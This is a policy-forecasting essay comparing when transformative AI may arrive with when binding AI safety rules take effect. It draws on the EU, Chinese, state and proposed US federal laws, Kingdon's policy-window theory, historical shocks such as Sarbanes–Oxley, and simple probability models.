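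Even this correction assumes that the planners know what they are building. Railway engineers know how long the track has to be, even though the railway may cost twice its budget. A laboratory that aims at transformative AI doesn't know, even to within a factor of ten, how much computation it needs, so its budget could be far too high as well as too low. A planner should use past overruns to correct the price of a given amount of computing and research, and treat the amount itself as a separate and much larger uncertainty.

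### How cost affects the window

The more computing power a project needs, the harder it also is to hide. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, needs land, a grid connection, tens of billions of dollars in equipment and often the consent of local residents. Rodriguez and Cox, describing a plan for a verified international slowdown, estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare. Under that plan, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

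Hundreds of organizations could afford a project that needs only $10 million of computing. The developer can rent chips from several cloud companies for a few months, and the work will look much like any other customer's. A regulator would have to watch all of those organizations, and might hear of the system only after it was finished.

Expensive projects become cheaper over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers can get the same ability from a tenth of the computation after about two years. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53, so a model as capable as the ones first covered could soon fall below the threshold.

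A project that is easy to see is easier to regulate, but it may still go unregulated. In 2026 the public could see data centers being built, yet federal law put no limit on what companies trained in them. Companies that spend this much can also afford lobbyists, and governments may want the investment.

A mistake about resources can therefore affect both dates that determine the window. A founder who underestimates what a project needs may expect to finish quickly and quietly, then spend years raising money in public while legislators take notice. If officials overestimate what it needs, they may watch only three or four giant companies and miss a smaller one that has found a cheaper method.

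Suppose an official thinks the requirement is equally likely to be 10²⁹ or 10³⁵ FLOP. In the resource example, the low figure put the milestone in late 2028 and the high one in mid-2034. The official expects rules in 2031 if the requirement is low, because many small projects are hard to track, but thinks they could arrive in 2030 if it is high. On these assumptions, there is a 50% chance that the technology arrives about two years before the rules. Averaging the two cases hides this risk, because the rules then arrive in mid-2030, about a year before the technology in late 2031.

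## Estimating how long binding rules take to arrive

The official in the last example could only guess when rules would arrive. Several governments have now drafted AI rules and put them into effect, so we can base estimates on how long that took, although the record is short and covers mostly proposals that succeeded.

### From a proposal to a working rule

A proposal goes through six stages before it constrains a developer, and it can stall or lose force at any of them.

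1. Drafting: someone has to write down exactly who must do what. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in September 2024, the working group he convened took until June 2025 to publish its final report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.
2. Passage: legislatures drop most bills. US states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or 12%, by an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill requiring safety plans from large developers cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.
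3. Signature: a governor or president can veto a bill, or delay and bargain. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act. She signed on December 19 after negotiating significant changes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.
4. Effective date: lawmakers give companies time to prepare, and can use that time to change their minds. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
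5. Guidance: regulators have to explain what general wording means in practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models was due by May 2, 2025. It came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties it explains began.
6. Enforcement: an official has to be willing to bring a case. A 2024 US law gave TikTok's Chinese owner until January 19, 2025 to sell the app or lose the American market. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that instruction for about a year.

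Even a rule in force can be revoked. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act requiring companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. The first reports were due 90 days later. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the United States had a binding federal rule on frontier development for about a year.

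### How long the stages have taken

The table dates each rule from its formal proposal. It includes two federal technology laws that don't govern AI development, because Congress has not yet passed one that does. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Months are rounded, so the parts don't always add up to the total.

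| Rule | Proposed | Became law | Duties apply | Months to pass | Months until duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| China's generative AI measures | Apr 2023 | Jul 2023 | Aug 2023 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| The same, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
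| New York's RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315, first duties | Jan 2025 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Illinois's SB 315, safety plans and audits | Jan 2025 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2028 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| US TikTok law | Mar 2024 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| US Take It Down Act, platform duties | Jun 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 11 | 12 | 23 |

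If California is counted from SB 1047 and Illinois up to its first duties, the median of the seven rules is 23 months.

A bill's formal starting date can mislead estimates of how long its rules took to arrive. Illinois's SB 315 began as a bill about predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026), and lawmakers later replaced its contents with AI rules. The Illinois Senate passed the AI version on May 21, 2026, and the governor signed it on July 6, less than seven weeks later. The EU's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they began to apply 32 months after its release.

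Using New York's signing date, by contrast, would underestimate the delay. Hochul and the legislature had agreed to rewrite the law, and the rewritten text didn't become law until March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The rewrite also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

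Most of the delay comes before enough lawmakers agree on a text. Once they agree, a bill can pass in weeks, as the Illinois and TikTok laws did. The wait between a rule becoming law and its duties applying ranges from one to 18 months, but lawmakers set it in the bill, so it is the one part of the schedule that a forecaster can look up.

The table also leaves out bills that failed. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the House floor, partly because Californians feared it would override their own stronger law. A forecaster who had applied the 23-month median to that bill would have expected working privacy rules by 2024.

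### What the rules require

SB 1047 would have been the strictest of the California bills. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also required yearly outside audits and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He signed SB 53 exactly one year later.

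SB 53 keeps the safety plan but not the shutdown duty, the audits or the ban. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report certain safety incidents within 15 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

New York's law is similar but covers more of a company's internal use of its models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, they must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can run entirely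 on unreleased models.

The RAISE Act also forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement does not work as a license, and a developer that has met it can keep training a dangerous model.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The rules on disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection take effect in January 2027, and those on safety frameworks and audits in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a national standard in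 practice because developers will offer their models in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

The EU's rules apply to models that companies place on its market. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and make it withdraw a model from the EU. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

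China's 2023 measures require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The company must also use lawfully obtained training data. The measures exclude systems that a company or institute develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they might not cover the most capable model in a Chinese laboratory.

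| Rule | Risk assessment or safety plan | Compulsory outside audit | Permission needed to train | Official power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | No | No | Can remove it from the EU market |
| China's 2023 measures | Before public launch | No | No | Can suspend a public service |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No, but a filing | No |
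| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2028 | From January 2028 | No | No |

California, where most leading American developers are based, has required developers to publish a safety plan and follow it since January 2026. Outside audits are due to become mandatory in January 2028. The table gives no date for requiring permission to train a model, and none of the state laws lets an official halt development.

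### The federal effort up to December 2026

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order placed no duty on developers. It could discourage states from passing laws, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

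On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged its safety framework the best proposed at the federal level, but thought the bill would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

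The draft's sponsors split it up because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to write the detailed regulations. Large developers must publish their safety plans, hire auditors and register within a year. The very largest get another year from the day the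 first outside verifier with room for a client is licensed. If licensing takes six months after the regulations come out, verifiers might not start work until two years after enactment.

The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official could raise that threshold but not lower it. As algorithms become more efficient, the leading developers would stay covered because they keep training larger models, but developers a year or two behind could fall below the threshold.

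As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If that clause took effect at enactment and the federal duties a year later, developers could have spent up to a year under neither the state nor the federal rules.

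Other bills would do more, or less, to restrict development:

- The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown rules would be due 90 days after enactment. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company could therefore lose control of an unreleased model during a test without triggering the shutdown power.
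- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Of the bills described here, only this one would stop training across the industry.
- Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on October 16. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has promised to rewrite.

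Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

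The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends. Lawmakers are also trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defense bill, but those would restrict foreign buyers, not what American companies train. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

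### Does law always lag behind technology?

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads.

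The EU ran into the first half of the dilemma when it began early but, in 2021, sorted AI by use, such as hiring or policing, because few lawmakers foresaw that one general-purpose model would do thousands of jobs. The second half is harder to see in the record so far, because growing dependence on AI has made regulation more contentious but not always weaker. California dropped its shutdown duty, New York cut its penalties and Colorado rewrote its law, all after industry or federal pressure. But Illinois added audits in 2026, when the companies were far richer than in 2024, and Trahan's revision is stricter than the original bill in several ways.

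A simpler claim is that law always lags behind technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. It holds up well when law is compared with AI capabilities. A rule that takes 23 months from proposal to first duty arrives after more than five doublings of METR's time horizon at the recent pace of 129 days. If AI systems can complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with 80% reliability when a lawmaker proposes the rule, then at that pace they will be able to complete tasks of about 130 hours, or three weeks' work, when it takes effect.

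The claim is weaker if the arrival of rules is compared with the arrival of harm. SB 53 took effect before any frontier model had caused a disaster of the size the law is meant to prevent (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). A long delay isn't inevitable either. China needed four months and Biden's reporting duty took three, because in each case one authority could act without a vote in a legislature. That also made Biden's order just as easy for Trump to cancel.

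Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Parts of the FRONTIER Act fit this advice. Officials would have to review the minimum contents of safety plans every year, and an order suspending a model would lapse unless the government justified it again.

### Low, middle and high estimates for a federal rule

This section estimates when a federal statute will give frontier developers enforceable safety duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. The estimates are for the date the first duties apply, and they assume that politics continues much as it is now, without a disaster or a sudden change in public opinion.

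The main obstacle is getting enough votes. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republican votes and Senate Democrats would need 11. Republicans could supply those votes, since the original bill had sponsors from both parties. But the White House has wanted a federal law largely to get rid of state laws. Trahan's revision would keep the strict ones, which makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but gives Trump less reason to sign it.

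The **low estimate** assumes Congress repeats the pace of the Take It Down Act, which also lapsed at the end of one Congress and passed early in the next. That act took 11 months to become law, and platforms had another year to comply. Counting from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would become law in June 2027 and its duties would start in June 2028.

In the **middle** scenario, no bill gets past the president before his term ends in January 2029. The new Congress and president then take about ten months to enact one, close to the time the California and New York laws and the Take It Down Act took. It becomes law in November 2029, and developers have a year to comply.

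In the **high estimate**, the dispute over state laws blocks a federal law for another four years, as it helped to block a privacy law. Congress then acts in the first year after the 2032 election and gives companies 18 months to prepare, as Illinois did.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill becomes law | June 2027 | November 2029 | December 2033 |
| Safety plans and audits | June 2028 | November 2030 | June 2035 |
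| Verifiers judge whether plans are adequate | June 2029 | November 2031 | June 2036 |

The government's power to suspend a dangerous model could start as soon as the FRONTIER Act becomes law, because the Act's emergency orders don't depend on the plans or the audits. A forecaster who cares most about that power should use the first row.

To estimate the chance of a law by each of the three dates, suppose Congress has a 30% chance of enacting one in 2027 or 2028. If it hasn't passed one by then, suppose the chance is 30% in 2029, when a new president takes office, and 20% in each of the next four years without a law. If a third of the chance for 2027 and 2028 falls in the first six months, the chance of a law by the low estimate is about 10%. The chance by the end of 2029 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, and by the end of 2033 it is 1 − 0.49 × 0.8⁴, or 80%. The remaining 20% covers laws enacted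 after 2033 and the possibility that Congress never enacts one.

These percentages are judgments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls the timing uncertain under divided government, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also warns that the path might not be quick. Changing the first percentage, the chance for 2027 and 2028, moves the median date for the first duties by only about a year. Raising it from 30% to 50% moves the median from late 2030 to late 2029, and lowering it to 15% moves the median to late 2031.

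A president could restore a federal reporting duty within a few months, as Biden did, but it would last only as long as a president wanted it. A federal requirement to get a license before training a model would probably arrive later than any date in the table. Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act includes one, and an agency would have to hire people who can assess a model before it is trained.

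## Allowing for events that hasten or delay regulation

The estimates in the last section assume that no disaster or sudden change in public opinion alters the politics of AI. Either could bring a federal law forward by years, and other events could delay it. Political scientists have studied how governments react to such events, and several events in 2026 provide tests of their ideas.

### How policy windows open and close

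The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explain that it applies when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon argued that major policy change is rare because it needs three conditions at once, which *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* sets out:

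- People are paying close attention to a problem, defined in a particular way.
- Somebody already has a solution that is technically and politically feasible.
- Policymakers have a motive and an opportunity to choose that solution.

Kingdon called the period when all three coincide a policy window. It is a short opportunity to pass a law, distinct from the window of unregulated development. If lawmakers use this opportunity, the new rules can end the unregulated period.

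Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention often shifts to another problem before lawmakers can design a solution from scratch, so advocates need a bill ready before the problem becomes prominent. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, adds that the effect of a crisis soon fades unless firmer evidence backs it up. A window can also close because the problem seems fixed, key people leave, or no single proposal prevails, as Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* notes.

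Rules made quickly may still be ineffective. When the pandemic stopped school exams in the UK, policymakers twice responded quickly with solutions that failed.

### The "AGI Sputnik"

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that they were losing a race. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) used the name "Sputnik" for an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and policymakers that useful, human-level AGI could arrive fairly soon. They thought governments were unlikely to ban AGI research either before or after such an achievement.

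Goertzel and Pitt argued that before a demonstration of AGI, officials would struggle to tell AGI research from ordinary AI, which is too useful to ban. After the demonstration, some countries might ban AGI, but others would continue for the benefits, and developers would make rapid progress while diplomats negotiated. But if the demonstration proved misleading and progress then stalled, they allowed that countries might have time to agree on treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

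*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) retells Goertzel and Pitt's argument more hopefully. It suggests that governments might need an AGI Sputnik before they regulate, but warns that AGI could then arrive before they finish negotiating. Goertzel and Pitt didn't present the demonstration as a route to regulation, so people who expect an AGI Sputnik to bring in rules are relying on Sotala and Yampolskiy's version.

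The original argument also applies only to an international ban. California required developers to publish safety plans without any other country's agreement. Goertzel and Pitt thought that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible, which was easier to believe in 2012 than it is now that frontier models need enormous data centers. They were also building their own AGI system, OpenCog, and argued that people should develop AGI sooner, so they had a reason to find bans unrealistic.

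Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument depends on whether AI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, but they don't discuss this. If the researchers behind a striking demonstration are too optimistic about the remaining work, progress may slow afterwards, and governments may get the time described in the exception. Sotala and Yampolskiy do think nobody should be very confident in forecasting that AGI is near, or that it isn't, because experts disagree so much and rarely learn quickly whether they were right.

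Sputnik led the United States to speed up its space program. Congress passed the law creating NASA within ten months of the launch, but countries did not sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit until 1967.

### Why there may be no alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any event short of AGI would produce agreement to act. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

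Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish if they left. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He argues that AI will only ever produce ambiguous warning signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Skeptics can explain away any later achievement the same way. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

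He has been right so far about the lack of agreement. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI around 2050, if it comes this century, and in September OpenAI's president hinted that the AGI era might be starting. But Congress can pass a law without agreeing that AGI is near. A senator can vote for a safety bill because of hackers, children's use of chatbots or the next election. One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, which suggests that governments could rehearse a response to a particular event even if they disagree about what it means.

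### What five events changed in 2026

In spring, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers could exploit software flaws much faster. By early May the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, the National Law Review reported. This was a large shift in rhetoric, but the order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

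The export controls on Mythos had legal force, but the government already had the power to impose them. On Kingdon's account, attention came too early, because the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal safety bill, didn't appear until June 4.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

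Congress had bills to choose from by then but passed none. The poll measures how many people are worried, not how many will vote on the issue. At the end of 2025, only 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem.

President Trump's statements about AI changed several times that fall. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner reported on October 4 that he had announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

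None of these four statements, made over 66 days, required any developer to do anything. A forecaster who revised the expected date of a federal law after each one would have moved it back and forth without good reason. White House support for a particular bill, or a signed order with deadlines and penalties, would be much better evidence.

A new legislature can open a policy window, and after the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3. But the same president can still veto the bills they pass. Representative Trahan released the outline of a stricter FRONTIER Act 16 days after the elections, which changed what Congress might consider but has not yet changed the law. Local ballot measures on data centers did have legal force, but they only govern where companies can build and don't restrict which models they can train.

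On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record.

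It is too soon to know whether the disclosure will lead to a law on AI. But the first official response fits Kingdon's account, because officials turned to a solution they already had, better encryption. This protects the networks but, like the export controls on Mythos, does not limit AI development. A shock is therefore most likely to speed up whichever measure is ready, even if that measure addresses a different part of the problem.

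### OpenAI's call for rules

OpenAI called for binding federal rules on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the window was open "for now" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

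Lehane uses "window" to mean the time before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them, as does Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Kingdon's window closes when lawmakers lose interest. A frightening new model could shorten Lehane's window and open one of Kingdon's at the same time.

OpenAI has a stake in what Congress writes. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier, so OpenAI would bear costs that smaller developers avoid. But it would also benefit, because one national standard is easier to follow than many different state laws, and a company that helps design the tests can steer them toward what it already does. Lehane also argues that people must trust AI before they will adopt it widely, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

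Support for a future federal law can also delay a state one. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The new essay avoids that problem by backing state laws until Congress acts. It endorses four California bills, including two on independent assessors and AI auditors, and acknowledges that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four. Endorsing a specific bill is a firmer commitment than calling for regulation generally, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps supporting it.

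### Five weeks for a law, nine years for a treaty

Congress can move quickly after a shock. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. The House passed a fairly mild bill on corporate accounting the following April, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one on June 18. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act 35 days later, on July 30, 2002. Only three members of Congress voted against the final version.

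All of Kingdon's conditions were in place. Two scandals had made the problem hard to deny, the Senate had a bill ready, and elections were about three months away. Companies still had time to prepare, because the law's most expensive requirement, a yearly audit of internal controls, didn't apply to large companies until financial years ending in November 2004 or later.

Regulating nuclear testing took much longer. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks in 1958 and spent years disagreeing about how to check for underground tests. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on a treaty in ten days by leaving out underground tests. They signed it more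 than nine years after the accident and kept testing underground for more than 25 years afterward.

Sarbanes–Oxley needed the consent of one government, while the test ban needed three rivals to believe they could catch one another cheating. An AI treaty would require rivals to have the same confidence. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find large data centers but can't show what is running inside them, and suggests that serious cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents. Goertzel and Pitt's argument therefore applies much more strongly to treaties than to national laws.

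But the Enron comparison may be too encouraging a guide to AI regulation. Investors and employees had already lost their savings by the time Congress acted, whereas most AI safety bills concern harm that hasn't happened. An AI accident with identifiable victims would be much more like WorldCom's collapse than a resignation or a test result is.

### What holds rules back

Competition with China is the most persuasive argument for opponents of regulation, because American rules would burden American companies but perhaps not Chinese ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even one country could defeat international regulation by refusing to cooperate. How far this justifies delay depends on the rule. A license that held up training for six months could erase a company's six-month lead, while publishing a safety plan takes little time by comparison. China has also had its own binding rules for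 public AI services since 2023.

Industry lobbying can stop or weaken a bill. According to The Wall Street Journal, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. The Centre for Future Generations reports that technology companies have also repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions. Lobbying can also promote regulation, as OpenAI's call for rules shows, although companies usually ask for rules they can accept.

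Failed forecasts can make people less willing to believe later ones. Yudkowsky says experts hesitate to call AGI close partly because of the bad feelings left by earlier periods of AI hype. The same could happen to warnings of danger, since a forecaster who correctly gives disaster a 20% chance in the coming year will still look wrong four times out of five. If out-of-control models haven't taken over the internet by September 2027, opponents of whatever bill is then before Congress will quote Dario Amodei's warning that they might, though he never said a takeover was certain.

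Too many proposals can also waste a policy window. Lawmakers who want to act can choose among audits, a shutdown power, a pause on development and Anthropic's own draft, and they may fail to unite behind any of them. A new task force or a voluntary industry standard could also waste the window by making the problem look solved.

Government delays sometimes keep existing rules in force. In December 2025 President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. It still hadn't finished in May, the National Law Review reported, and companies had to keep obeying those laws.

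### Adding shocks to the estimate

The "No shocks" column below gives the last section's estimates for a federal safety law. To allow for shocks, suppose there is a 30% chance each year of an event large enough to open a policy window. Shocks then add a separate 7.5% chance of a law each year if one in four such events leads to a law, or 15% if half do.

| Law enacted by the end of | No shocks | One shock in four leads to a law | Half of shocks lead to a law |
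|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| 2029 | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| 2033 | 80% | 88% | 94% |

For example, the 40% is 1 − 0.7 × 0.925². The median enactment date moves from December 2029 to mid-2029 in the second column of percentages, and to January 2029 in the third. These inputs are guesses, but neither Mythos nor the September resignations led to a federal law in 2026, which is a reason to prefer the lower success rate.

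The calculation leaves out events that delay a law, such as a military crisis with China or a successful lobbying campaign. A forecaster can allow for them by lowering the starting percentages. If such delays cut the chance of an ordinary law by the end of 2028 from 30% to 15%, and one shock in four leads to a law, the total chance of a law by then is 27%, slightly below the 30% expected without shocks or delays.

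Passing a law quickly may not be enough. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act five weeks after an alarming demonstration, developers would publish their first safety plans about 13 months after the demonstration. That would be in time if companies needed 17 months to build systems far beyond the one that caused the alarm. If they needed only six months, the only part of the Act that could help is the power to suspend a dangerous model, which could take effect the day the president signed the Act.

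## Calculating which comes first, powerful AI or binding rules

Whether a law arrives before powerful AI depends on two uncertain dates. Comparing their medians is not enough to tell which will come first, so the calculation below combines the uncertainty in both. Its inputs are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and readers can substitute their own estimates.

### A constant chance each year

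Let A be the median number of years until transformative AI, and R the median number of years until binding rules. A might be about 15 based on AI Impacts' latest survey, or closer to two based on the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. R has to measure the wait for a particular duty to become binding, and is estimated from the record of lawmaking.

The simplest assumption is that each event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. The probability that AI has not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/A), which halves every A years. For rules it is 2^(−t/R). If the two events are independent:

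probability that AI comes first = R / (A + R)

median length of the window = A × R / (A + R)

*Review of the exponential distribution* (Sigman, 2016) proves the results behind both formulas. An event with a median wait of A years happens at a rate proportional to 1/A. The rates of independent events add up, so the earlier of the two has a rate proportional to 1/A + 1/R. The probability that AI comes first is its share of that total.

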